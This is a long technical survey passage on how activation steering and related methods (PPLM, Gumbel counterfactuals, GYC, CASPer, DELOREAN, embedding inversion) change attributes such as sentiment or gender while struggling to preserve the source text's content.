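PPLM's objective does not include the source. A sentiment classifier would presumably rate "I am very pleased with the spa" at least as highly as the version with "service", so losing the word would carry no penalty. Steering with a fixed vector involves no objective during generation, because researchers computed the vector beforehand from other texts.

PPLM limits how far the output can move with a KL penalty, which measures the distance from what the unsteered model would write rather than from the source. The toy case shows how different these two distances are. The table gives the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) between each of four next-word distributions and the unsteered one.

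| Next-word distribution | KL divergence from the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| Weak steering, shift (0, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| Always "service" | 0.55 |
| Strong steering, shift (0, 2) | 0.64 |
| Always "queue" | 1.55 |

A rewriter that always kept the source's word "service" would incur a penalty of 0.55, about ten times the penalty for the weak shift and nearly as large as the penalty for the strong one. If the source had been about a queue, always keeping the word "queue" would incur a penalty of 1.55, more than twice the penalty for strong steering, which almost never writes that word. The penalty is highest for reproducing words to which the model gives low probability. In a real text, those are often the names, figures and odd details that a rewrite most needs to keep.

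The penalty protects the source better when the source is in the prompt and the unsteered model tends to copy it. If that model gave "queue" a probability of 0.9, always writing "queue" would incur a penalty of only 0.11. How well the penalty protects the source therefore depends on how reliably the unsteered model copies it. PPLM also updates the source's cache entries, which can weaken this protection.

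### A direction that carries content

In the toy case, the steering direction was pure sentiment. A real one usually comes from averaged examples, and averaging removes only the random differences between the two groups. Suppose the unhappy customers complain mostly about service, and the happy ones praise other things. The difference between the averages might then be (−1, 2) instead of (0, 2). Adding it moves the activation to (0, 2), which cuts the probability of "service" to 0.12 and raises "spa" to 0.87. The opposite error could be harmless here, because a vector of (1, 2) would give "service" and "spa" a probability of about 0.50 each.

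In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) describes a fixed steering direction that was meant to shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but that also changed other things. Vitenko took 35 points in one worked solution where the model was about to express doubt with a word such as "Wait". One network described the activation at each point in words, and Vitenko edited each description so that it predicted an ordinary next step instead. Another network turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the steering direction was the average difference between them.

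Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the output of Qwen3-1.7B by 45.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics, and accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models of every size, and the direction did not distinguish necessary checks from unnecessary ones. At full strength, where the added vector is as long as the activation itself, the 1.7-billion-parameter model also switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts at hard problems, although none of the edits concerned language. That rate is a poor guide to how often a steered review would change language, because the added vector was so large and a mathematical solution is not a rewrite. It is still a reason to check steered text for changes that nobody thought to measure.

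Being able to inspect a steering vector for unwanted content before using it would help. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tried to do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a steering vector represents its concept, the breakdown should include that concept's feature. Shukla tested 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work without representing the concept, or the autoencoder's features may not accurately capture what the model represents. Either way, people cannot yet reliably tell from a vector's features whether it will change the topic as well as the sentiment.

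### Early changes affect later ones

The toy case ends after one word, but in a longer text a replaced word also affects what follows. After "I am very pleased with the spa", a model is likely to mention pools or massages, and it may do so even if the steering stops there.

Changing one word can also require other changes to keep the sentence grammatical. One rewrite from Madaan and colleagues was "I am very pleased to get a good service". The model wrote "to" where the source has "with", so a verb had to follow and the original ending no longer fitted.

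The chance that a passage survives steering unchanged falls quickly with its length. Suppose each token has a 95 per cent chance of surviving as long as everything before it is unchanged. A 7-token sentence then survives whole with probability 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, and a 25-token passage with probability 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28. After the first change, the 95 per cent no longer applies, because the model is now continuing a different text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) found in their experiments that slight differences in token choice quickly grew into large differences in meaning.

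### Fresh sampling changes words too

A model that samples its words can depart from the source even without steering. In the toy case, the unsteered model writes "service" 58 per cent of the time, so a fresh sample would replace the word 42 per cent of the time. The weak shift (0, 0.5) raises this to 45 per cent. Steering therefore accounts for only 3 of the 45 percentage points, but someone who compared only the source and the weakly steered rewrite might blame steering for all of them.

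Greedy decoding removes randomness, but it reproduces a source text only if each word was the model's most probable next word. If the source contains "queue" where the model gives another word a higher probability, greedy decoding replaces "queue" even without steering.

Isolating the effect of steering requires generating both versions of a text with the same random sampling noise. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method for this.

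### Gumbel counterfactual generation

Sampling from a steered model shows what that model tends to write, but not what a particular sentence would have become if the model had been steered when writing it. Ravfogel and colleagues take this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates interventions, in which someone changes a system and observes the result, from counterfactuals, which concern how a single past outcome would have differed.

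The method starts by writing the sampling step in a different form:

next token = argmax over w of [logit(w) + noise(w)]

The program adds a random number to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability, so the distribution of the model's outputs is unchanged, but all the randomness is in the added noise. Once the noise is fixed, the logits fully determine the text.

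Steering changes the logits and leaves the noise alone. To find out what steering would have done to an existing text, the program needs the noise behind that text. Nobody recorded it, but the text narrows it down, because the noise must have made each observed token win. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the unsteered model over the text and compute the logits at every position.
2. For each observed token, draw a winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(logit).
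3. For every other token in the vocabulary, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, and cut the distribution off at the winning total.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals. What remains is a set of noise values that could have produced the text.
5. Run the steered model from the beginning, add the same noise to its logits at each position, and pick the highest total. If the new text runs longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

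In the toy case, suppose the source's word is "service", and the logits are 2 for "service" and 1 each for "spa" and "queue". The shift in the second step is log 12.83, or about 2.55. Suppose the program draws a winning total of 2.1 for "service", then 1.3 for "spa" and 1.2 for "queue". Subtracting the logits gives noise of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the totals after adding this noise to the steered logits.

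| Word | Noise | No steering | Shift (0, 0.5) | Shift (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service | 0.1 | **2.1** | **2.1** | 2.1 |
| spa | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | **3.3** |
| queue | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

The weak shift keeps "service", but the strong one replaces it with "spa". With this noise, the word changes once the sentiment coordinate rises by more than 0.8.

Other noise values could also have produced "service", and with some of them steering would replace the word more easily. Averaging over all the noise values that could have produced "service" gives the share of cases in which steering would have replaced it.

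| Steering | Replaced with fresh sampling | Replaced with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% |
| Shift (0, 0.5) | 45% | 12% |
| Shift (0, 2) | 73% | 58% |

Without steering, reusing the noise always returns the original word, so any change that appears when steering is added comes from the steering. Reusing the noise therefore makes it easy to tell weak steering from no steering, a difference that fresh sampling almost hides.

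The Gumbel form also has a useful property called counterfactual stability, which fresh sampling lacks. A token can replace the original only if the intervention raised its probability by a larger factor than the original's. Steering towards positive sentiment makes "queue" less likely and doesn't change the logit of "service", so "service" can turn into "spa" but never into "queue".

### How far to trust the inferred noise

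The noise is part of a model of how the text was generated, and other models fit the same probabilities. One common sampling method divides a line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each word, as long as that word's probability, and picks the word whose segment contains a random point. Reusing that point after steering also gives a counterfactual, but the result depends on the order of the words. The weak shift would replace "service" in 5 per cent of cases if the order is "service", "spa", "queue", and in 21 per cent if it is "queue", "service", "spa". The Gumbel method gives 12 per cent in any order.

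Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise with a result from the psychology of decisions. Suppose a choice among more than two options is made by adding independent noise from one distribution to fixed scores. If the choice probabilities follow the softmax, the noise must be Gumbel noise. They accept that other stable ways of sampling could lead to different counterfactuals. The 12 per cent figure therefore depends on a well-motivated assumption that no experiment on the model's outputs alone could confirm.

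Reusing the noise does not stop early changes from affecting later words. The program stores the noise by position. In the complaint, the noise that makes "service" more likely is stored for the seventh word. If the steered model adds a word early in the sentence, "service" would come eighth, where the stored noise does not make it more likely.

### What the method found in real models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on GPT2-XL and LLaMA models. The first, MEMIT, edits a small part of a model's weights to change one fact. They used it to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. The second was activation steering, for which they used two methods. One shifts activations in the attention layers towards truthful answers. The other, MiMiC, changes activations for male biographies so that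 their average and spread match those for female ones. They fitted MiMiC on 15,000 pairs of biographies of professors and applied it at layer 16. The third intervention was instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests.

To look for side effects, they tested sentences that should have been unrelated to these changes. They gave each original model the first five words of random sentences from English Wikipedia and let it write up to 25 more tokens, producing 500 sentences for each pair of models. They then inferred the noise, ran the changed model with the same noise, and measured the normalised edit distance between the two versions of each sentence. A perfectly targeted intervention would leave nearly all of these sentences unchanged.

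| Model | Intervention | Intended change | Side effect on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | Louvre in Rome, or koalas in New Zealand | Edit distance of 10–15% |
| GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b | MiMiC steering | Male to female | Larger than with MEMIT |
| Honest LLaMA | Steering of attention layers | More truthful answers | Larger than with MEMIT |
| LLaMA3-8b | Instruction tuning | Following requests | Larger than with MEMIT |

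The method reproduces the original text exactly when there is no intervention, so sampling randomness does not inflate these distances. The researchers conclude that even steering designed to be minimal considerably changes unrelated text. But the distance does not measure how much the changes matter, because it counts a harmless synonym and a false fact the same.

In the examples from instruction tuning, some changes corrected an error and others did not. In one, the original model called an Egyptian squash player a weightlifter, and the tuned model corrected this. In another, the original model wrongly described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the tuned model wrongly described the same person as a politician. In a third, a continuation about a song on a limited-edition vinyl record became one about a live album. Both are plausible, but the second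 does not preserve the content of the first.

The researchers also examined sentences that the Louvre edit should have changed. They had GPT2-XL write about the museum and kept the 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6 per cent placed the museum in Rome and 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris. When the city changed, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding year changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. In another, a visit to see the artworks became a tour of the city's attractions.

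Ravfogel and colleagues offer two explanations. The edit may have side effects, or the model may associate certain places with certain continuations. The pope fits the second explanation well, since a text about Rome is more likely to mention one. As in the toy case after "spa", one change makes whatever usually goes with it more likely. It can also be hard to say which changes a request requires. A historian might argue that a Louvre in Rome would need a different founder, but someone who asked only for a different city would count the pope as drift.

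The sentences were short, the models are old and small by current standards, and the changed model never had the original in its prompt to copy. The results therefore show that interventions have side effects when randomness is held fixed, but they don't show how much of the source a current model would lose when rewriting a text included in its prompt.

### More strength can bring a different change

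So far, a stronger push has meant more of the same change, but this doesn't always hold. Many researchers assume that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. They usually also expect a larger step along a direction to produce more of its concept, and the sum of two directions to produce both concepts at once. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each expectation.

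In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment, as judged by a language model. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

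Steered text can drift from the source because the layers after the steered one are not linear. Suppose one unit in a later layer is active only when the sentiment coordinate is between 1 and 3, and another only when it is between 5 and 7. If the coordinate starts at 0, a push of 2 activates only the first unit, and a push of 6 activates only the second. Raising the strength to get a more positive review could therefore produce a different kind of text.

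It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties, but most people steer with a difference of averages, which isn't trained to have them. Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are odd too and that trained vectors steer better while maintaining quality. These are reasons to accept trained vectors as a fair test of the hypothesis, but they don't show that averaged vectors change their effect with strength in the same way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. The experiments show that users can't assume a particular vector is linear and need to test it at the strength they intend to use.

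For ordinary directions and moderate strengths, there is evidence that the linear picture works well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares 14 directions that run from the difference of averages to the direction of a trained classifier, or probe. It measures how strongly each one steers when all of them are allowed the same amount of side effect. The prediction is that

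relative effect ≈ relative strength × cosine

where both relative values compare a direction with the difference of averages, and the cosine measures how closely the two directions align. If a direction has a cosine of 0.4 and can be pushed 1.4 times as hard before it reaches the limit on side effects, it should have 0.56 times the effect. In all six combinations of concept and model, this rule reproduced the shape of the measured results, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00, although in places it predicted too small an effect. The probe directions steered weakly because their cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46. For rewriting, the implication is that a poorly aligned direction needs more side effects to achieve the same change of attribute.

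This is compatible with Hewitt's results, because the rule describes how directions compare within a limit on side effects, while Hewitt searched for vectors that behave very differently at different strengths.

The right strength also varies from one text to another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the strength at which the target concept first appeared in each test sample. Samples with similar difference vectors did not tend to need similar strengths; the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. A strength that is just enough for one review may therefore be too much for another with a similar difference vector, and a single setting for a whole collection will push some texts further than they need. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had concluded that steering vectors do not yet produce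 the desired behaviour reliably enough across settings.

### Whether the course of a text survives

Even when steering changes many words, the text might still develop in roughly the same way. Jafari and colleagues looked for this in the activations. Their method, MetaSteer, trains small additions to the attention layers instead of adding a fixed vector, so the shift depends on the context. They represented each sentence by a hidden state, which turns a text into a path with one point per sentence. They compared the paths with and without steering by position, velocity (the step from one point to the next) and curvature (how the path bends).

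Steering moved the paths to a different position but preserved some aspects of their velocity and curvature. This suggests a more orderly effect than one might expect from Hewitt's experiments. The average shift pointed in much the same direction as an ordinary steering vector for some concepts, but was less closely aligned with it for others.

However, a text's path can stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose the three sentences of a text are represented by the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding (0, 2) to each gives (0, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 3). The steps between the points are the same, so velocity and curvature have not changed. But if the second coordinate represented the topic, every sentence would now be about something else. To show that the meaning survived, researchers would also have to compare the content of the sentences.

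Jafari and colleagues' results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, show more directly what users lose. The benchmark scores answers separately for the target concept, fluency and how well they follow the user's instruction. In all six models, MetaSteer scored higher on concept and fluency than a prompt that asked for the concept. It scored lower on following the instruction in five of the six, by between 0.03 and 0.30 points, with the prompt scoring between 1.77 and 1.89.

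## How can steering be tied to the source text?

PPLM and fixed steering vectors push a text towards an attribute without comparing it with a source. Four designs published between 2020 and 2024 use the source at different points in the process. GYC searches for activations that make the model reproduce the source, and CASPer steers a model that already reproduces its input. DELOREAN penalises distance from the original words. The fourth turns the whole text into one vector, changes the vector and converts it back into words. All four use models that are small by current standards.

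### GYC: reproduce the source, then change it

GYC, which Madaan and colleagues built on GPT-2, produced most of the rewrites of "I am very disappointed with the service" in the first section. Like PPLM, it changes the key-value cache H, but in two stages.

In the first stage, the program looks for a change ΔH that makes GPT-2 write the source. It maximises a proximity score:

Lₚ = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, H + ΔH)

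Here xₜ is the source's token at position t. The score is zero if the model gives every source token a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. If GPT-2 gives "disappointed" a probability of 0.02 after "I am very", that word adds −3.9 to the score. A cache change that raises the probability to 0.9 improves this to −0.1.

Madaan and colleagues first tried to fit all the tokens at once. The gradient was strongest at the last word, and the search got stuck before it got the rest of the sentence right. Working from left to right with a fixed number of updates per token was slow and gave poor results. The version that worked adds the next token to the objective as soon as the model reproduces the current one, and steps back if the model stops reproducing an earlier one.

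The second stage changes the text. It maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = λₚ · Lₚ + λₐ · Lₐ + λₑ · Lₑ

Lₐ measures the attribute and Lₑ measures diversity. In the first stage, λₚ is 1 and the other weights are zero. Once the model reproduces the source, λₚ drops to 0.02 and the other two weights become nonzero.

GYC can score the attribute in two ways. Its sentiment classifier reads the token probabilities directly, so the program can compute a gradient with respect to the cache. Other tools need a finished text, such as a tagger that finds place names. For these, the program samples several texts, gives each one a reward r, and uses a technique called REINFORCE:

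Lₐ = Σ rₖ · log p(yₖ)

Raising this sum makes the texts with high rewards more probable.

The diversity term is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.08. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.98 for the toy case of "service", "spa" and "queue" before steering. The term stops the model from returning the source unchanged and gives software testers varied sentences. But it rewards uncertainty at every position, including those where the source's word should stay.

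The proximity term does little to prevent this in the second stage. If the probability of one source word falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the objective falls by 2.2 with a weight of 1, but by only 0.04 with a weight of 0.02. Much of the protection must therefore come from starting the search at activations that reproduce the source, since it may reach the new attribute before moving far from them.

GYC sometimes changes only the necessary word, as when it turned "The beer is awful" into "The beer is amazing". But a complaint about lazy staff became "The wait staff and volunteers are always ready to offer their assistance", which is positive but invents the volunteers. "I had a great experience here" became "I had to write about this", which keeps the first two words but loses the experience and the sentiment. In another test, the goal was to change the location in "My friend lives in beautiful London",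 but one output was "My friend lives in gorgeous London", which changes the adjective instead.

GYC has to repeat the token-by-token search for every new source. The restaurant and business reviews in the tests had at most 15 words, and Madaan and colleagues say that reconstructing longer sentences takes a lot of computation.

### CASPer: steer a model that already copies

Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, report that GYC's reconstruction fails on long and complex texts. Their method, CASPer, avoids the search by replacing GPT-2 with BART. BART's encoder turns the whole source into a set of vectors, and its decoder attends to those vectors while writing a new text. Without steering, BART returns an almost exact copy of its input.

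Using BART adds the source to the Bayes' rule formula behind PPLM. If the attribute depends only on the finished text, the formula becomes

p(y | x, a) ∝ p(y | x) · p(a | y)

The first factor is now p(y | x) instead of p(y), so it favours texts that BART would write from this particular source.

CASPer adds a change ΔHₜ to the decoder's last hidden state at each position, just before the model computes the logits. It leaves the encoder's vectors unchanged, so the decoder has an intact encoding of the source at every step, which is not the case in PPLM.

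The program chooses the changes by minimising

L = −log p(a | y) + Σ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄ₜ)

where pₜ is BART's unsteered next-token distribution and p̄ₜ is the steered one. The paper prints a minus sign before the KL term, but its text describes keeping the output close to unsteered BART, and a figure caption states that the method minimises the divergence. Only the plus sign matches that description.

The complaint shows how much the sign matters. Suppose BART gives each source word a probability of 0.9 and its replacement 0.1, and steering swaps these probabilities wherever it changes a word. Each swap then adds 1.76 to the divergence. Suppose a classifier gives the three versions below probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.97 of being positive.

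| Version | −log p(a given y) | Divergence | Loss with plus sign | Loss with minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed with the service | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| pleased with the service | 0.05 | 1.76 | **1.81** | −1.71 |
| pleased with the spa | 0.03 | 3.52 | 3.55 | **−3.49** |

With the plus sign, the version that changes only the sentiment has the lowest loss. Replacing "service" as well would improve the classifier's score by only 0.02 and add 1.76 to the divergence. With the minus sign, the version that diverges most has the lowest loss.

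The divergence term penalises wanted and unwanted changes equally, so "pleased" incurs the same penalty as "spa". Steering favours "pleased" only because the classifier rewards it much more. The method therefore works best when BART copies reliably and the attribute depends on a few words.

Each rewrite takes about 100 gradient steps, compared with about 10 for PPLM, according to the paper. Each output still needs its own optimisation, but not GYC's reconstruction stage.

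The published outputs show that a model that copies text well can still fail to preserve its source when steered. One film review asked who had given the film "an 8.1 rating". All five positive rewrites went wrong at that number and continued with some form of the invented name "Asgard", and one became praise for a Nordic film. Here too, an early change affected all the text after it.

In another test, the goal was to add a location to reviews that did not mention one. For a review that referred to King Solomon, all five outputs ended with a stray mention of Riyadh, such as "Riyadh is". A tagger would detect the place name, but the mention makes no sense. One version of a review of "a wonderful little production" described a series about a BBC crew in Africa. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha consider content well preserved in the sentiment rewrites because they all discuss films and actors. That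 may be enough for generating varied test data, but not for someone who wants the same review with a different sentiment.

### DELOREAN: pull towards the original words

*Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) presents DELOREAN, a program that rewrites the endings of stories. Each story has five sentences. Someone changes the second, and DELOREAN must adapt the last three to the new event while editing them as little as possible. In one story, a Halloween party becomes a *Game of Thrones* party, so a guest who dressed as a skeleton should now dress as a character from the series. The change is to an event rather than to sentiment or style, but it conflicts with preserving the source in the same way.

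The paper describes the method as updating the output's internal representation. The numbers it updates are the logits for each position in the ending, not the activations inside GPT-2's layers. The procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-2 reads the changed opening and drafts an ending. The program keeps all the logits at each position instead of only the chosen words.
2. A backward pass moves these logits towards the original ending.
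3. A forward pass goes through the ending from left to right. At each position, GPT-2 computes new logits from the opening and the draft so far, and the program mixes them with the logits from the backward pass.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps for 5 or 10 rounds, then samples a text.

The backward pass minimises the KL divergence between the original ending and the draft:

L = Σ KL(zₙ ‖ softmax(ỹₙ / τ))

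Here ỹₙ holds the draft's logits at position n, τ is a temperature, and zₙ gives the original token a probability of 1. Each term therefore reduces to −log p(original token). With τ = 1, its gradient is p − 1 for the original token's logit and p for every other token's logit, where p is that token's current probability. A step against the gradient raises the original token's logit and lowers the others, most strongly where the original token is unlikely. Unlike PPLM's KL penalty, this penalty measures distance from the source text.

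The forward pass then combines the two sets of logits:

ỹₙ = 0.92 · forward + 0.08 · backward

The forward logits make the text follow from the new opening, and they have far more weight than the backward logits. Suppose each position has two candidate words, and the backward pass has set the original word's logit to 5 and the other's to 1.

| Original word and rival | Forward logits | Mixed logits | Original word's probability |
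|---|---|---|---|
| skeleton, Stark | 1 and 3 | 1.32 and 2.84 | 12% rises to 18% |
| party, event | 2 and 2.1 | 2.24 and 2.01 | 48% rises to 56% |

The output keeps the original word where GPT-2 gives it and the alternatives similar probabilities, but not where GPT-2 gives another word a much higher probability. This helps with "skeleton", because the new opening makes the old word wrong. But GPT-2 can also give another word a much higher probability where the new event doesn't require a change, and the original word is replaced there too.

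The loss also compares the endings position by position. If the draft adds a word near the start of a sentence, the loss matches each later position with the wrong original word. In "She happily looked forward to wearing it", it would pull the second word towards "looked" and the third towards "forward", although these are now the third and fourth words. Qin and colleagues generate the three sentences separately, which should stop the mismatch from spreading to the next sentence.

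In the last step, the program produces eight candidate endings with different settings, and BERT, a model trained partly to judge whether one sentence follows another, ranks them. The score adds how well the ending follows the opening to how well its sentences follow each other. It does not compare the candidates with the original ending, so the top-ranked candidate can be the one that changed the original most.

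The method needs no training, but it repeats a lot of computation. Four of the eight settings use 5 rounds and four use 10, so GPT-2 processes each sentence 60 times if the program runs each setting separately. The backward passes add 5 to 15 gradient updates per round. These updates take little compute when the loss depends only on the logits, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through GPT-2.

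In a successful example, Tara orders a shirt online instead of going to the mall, so the new ending has someone send her the shirt. It keeps the final sentence, "She looked forward to wearing it". Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) found in *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* that DELOREAN often made much larger edits and strayed from the original storyline, although its KL term kept it closer to that storyline than plain GPT-2. *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?* (2022) describes COLD, a later method for the same tasks, which combines the constraints in one energy function and uses its gradient to guide the text.

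### Changing a vector and turning it back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, changed the gender in short biographies without steering a text generator directly. They turned each biography into a single vector, or embedding, with the encoder GTR-base, changed the embedding and converted it back into text:

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

Here, s is the biography, enc is the encoder, f changes the gender, and enc⁻¹ is the conversion back to text, called inversion. They used MiMiC for f, one of the steering methods in the Gumbel experiments. They also tried MiMiC+, which moves the vector further along the line between the average male and female vectors, and LEACE, which removes the information that a linear classifier could use to tell the groups apart.

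In this design, the embedding is the only record of the source, so any detail that the encoder leaves out or the inversion cannot recover is lost, even if f changes only gender.

The inversion method comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They wanted to know whether someone who stole a database of embeddings could recover the texts. The goal is to find the text whose embedding is closest to a target e:

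x̂ = argmax cos(enc(x), e)

There are too many possible texts to try them all, so two trained models do the search:

1. The first model writes a guess from the target embedding.
2. The encoder turns the guess into an embedding.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
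4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the embeddings match or it reaches a limit.

One of their examples is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, who was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

| Round | Date and place in the guess | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen (one comma missing) | 0.99 |
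| 4 | Exact text | 1.00 |

In the second round, the cosine had already reached 0.99, but the day and the town were still wrong. Dates and places can therefore change with little effect on the embedding, which makes them easy to lose. Changing the embedding first may also leave no text that matches the new vector exactly, so the search would have no perfect match to confirm that it has found the right details.

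### How much text survives inversion

Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly when they used 50 rounds and a search that kept several guesses at each round. They recovered 40.2 per cent with 20 rounds and a single guess. For an OpenAI encoder, the more thorough search recovered 60.9 per cent of passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0 per cent of those of about 81 tokens.

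Exact recovery is a strict test, and many of the failures were close. In clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, the method recovered 89 per cent of full names but only 26 per cent of whole notes. Recovery also requires a precise embedding. A small amount of random noise, which reduced the quality of search results by 2 per cent, cut the BLEU score of the recovered text to 13 per cent of its original value. A gender change also gives the inversion models a vector that did not come directly from a text, although the change is not random noise.

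In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested a lighter search on texts of 60 to 80 characters, allowing five corrections and one guess at a time. They recovered 11.1 per cent of general instructions exactly from GTR-base and 24.5 per cent from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the highest rate among the three encoders tested. They caution against comparing these figures directly with the 92 per cent, because the texts and settings differ. Still, the results show that a newer encoder alone does not make a quick inversion reliable.

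Most of the computation goes into training. With GTR-base and five GPUs, Elaasar and Lopes took about 4 hours to train the first model and 28 to train the corrector. Avitan and colleagues trained their models on 64-token passages and then on biographies. Each rewrite took 20 correction steps, with four guesses kept at each step. The models can be reused for other texts and attributes without a new gradient search, which is an advantage over GYC and CASPer.

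### Did the gender change, and did the text stay readable?

Annotators usually perceived the intended gender after MiMiC. For biographies changed from female to male, the share perceived as male rose from 3 to 82 per cent. In the other direction, the share perceived as female rose from 10 to 86 per cent. LEACE removes the difference between the groups, which was meant to remove gender rather than reverse it. The resulting text was not neutral, since the share of originally female biographies perceived as male rose from 11 to 66 per cent.

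Avitan and colleagues also measured perplexity with the language models Mistral-7B and GPT-2. The measurements included biographies that had gone through inversion without a gender change.

| Biographies | Perplexity, Mistral-7B | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Inversion only | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

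Inversion alone halved the biographies' perplexity under GPT-2, and changing the gender made little further difference. A rewrite should not be much more predictable than its source, so the drop is not simply an improvement. Avitan and colleagues conclude that inversion simplifies the biographies. Replacing unusual details with common ones would also lower the perplexity.

Human readers judged the rewrites less favourably than the perplexities suggest. When MiMiC changed female biographies to male, annotators found the original more readable in 71 of 100 comparisons and the rewrite in 21. For grammar, they preferred the original in 37 cases and the rewrite in 6, with 57 ties. The paper reports no significant loss of grammar, but it tested whether annotators preferred the original in more than half of all comparisons, so ties made a loss harder to detect. Annotators preferred the original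 in 86 per cent of the 43 comparisons that were not ties.

### What else changed in the biographies

One original biography describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer on the Super Lawyers list for 2017–2018. The MiMiC version describes "Ms. Wax", changes the listing year to 2016 and adds practice areas including real estate, bankruptcy and family law. It also omits the statement that Wax may practise before the Florida courts. MiMiC+ changes the name to "Ms. Barry" and gives her a family law practice that includes child custody.

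The changed year probably comes from inversion. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their inversion model often alters numbers and places, and the Nabo Gass example shows how little a date affects the embedding. Inversion can also damage larger facts, such as a person's profession. A classifier trained on the original biographies identified professions with 86.42 per cent accuracy, while one trained on biographies that had gone through inversion without a gender change reached 81.52 per cent. Some of that drop may reflect a difference in style between the training and test texts.

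The practice areas are harder to explain. The original mentions only "a variety of different issues", so inversion could have filled in typical areas of law, but the gender change also adds content. To separate the two effects, Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies after inversion with and without the gender change. Changing male to female made "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" more common, and "hardware" and "enterprise" less common. Both sets of texts had gone through inversion, so inversion alone cannot easily explain these differences. Family law and child custody fit the same pattern.

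Steering a biography from male to female can change its facts. After inversion alone, one doctor had a certificate from the American Board of Pediatrics. When the gender was also changed, the certificate came from an academy of nurse practitioners. In a MiMiC+ example, the same change turned an MD into an RN (registered nurse). The direction between male and female biographies evidently includes the jobs that men and women tend to have in the data, just as a sentiment direction can include what happy customers tend to review.

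A single pair still cannot show what caused every difference, because a slightly different vector can change the corrector's guesses. One nurse's biography remained female after a MiMiC edit meant to make it male, but her master's degree changed from nursing to cardiology. For Barry Wax, the paper does not show the result of inversion alone. Running the inversion several times with and without the gender change would show whether family law appears only when the gender changes.

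## How do methods that edit only selected words work?

Local editing leaves most of the source text unchanged, whereas a steered model writes every word of a rewrite afresh and can change any of them. A local editing program first chooses which words to change, then what to replace them with. In "I am very disappointed with the service", it might mask "disappointed", which leaves "I am very ___ with the service", and fill the gap with "pleased". It copies the other six words, so the result depends on which words it masks and what it puts in their place.

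### Choosing where to edit

The simplest way to find the words that carry an attribute is to count. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, compared how often a word or short phrase occurs in texts with the source's attribute and in texts with the opposite one:

salience = (count in texts with the attribute + λ) / (count in other texts + λ)

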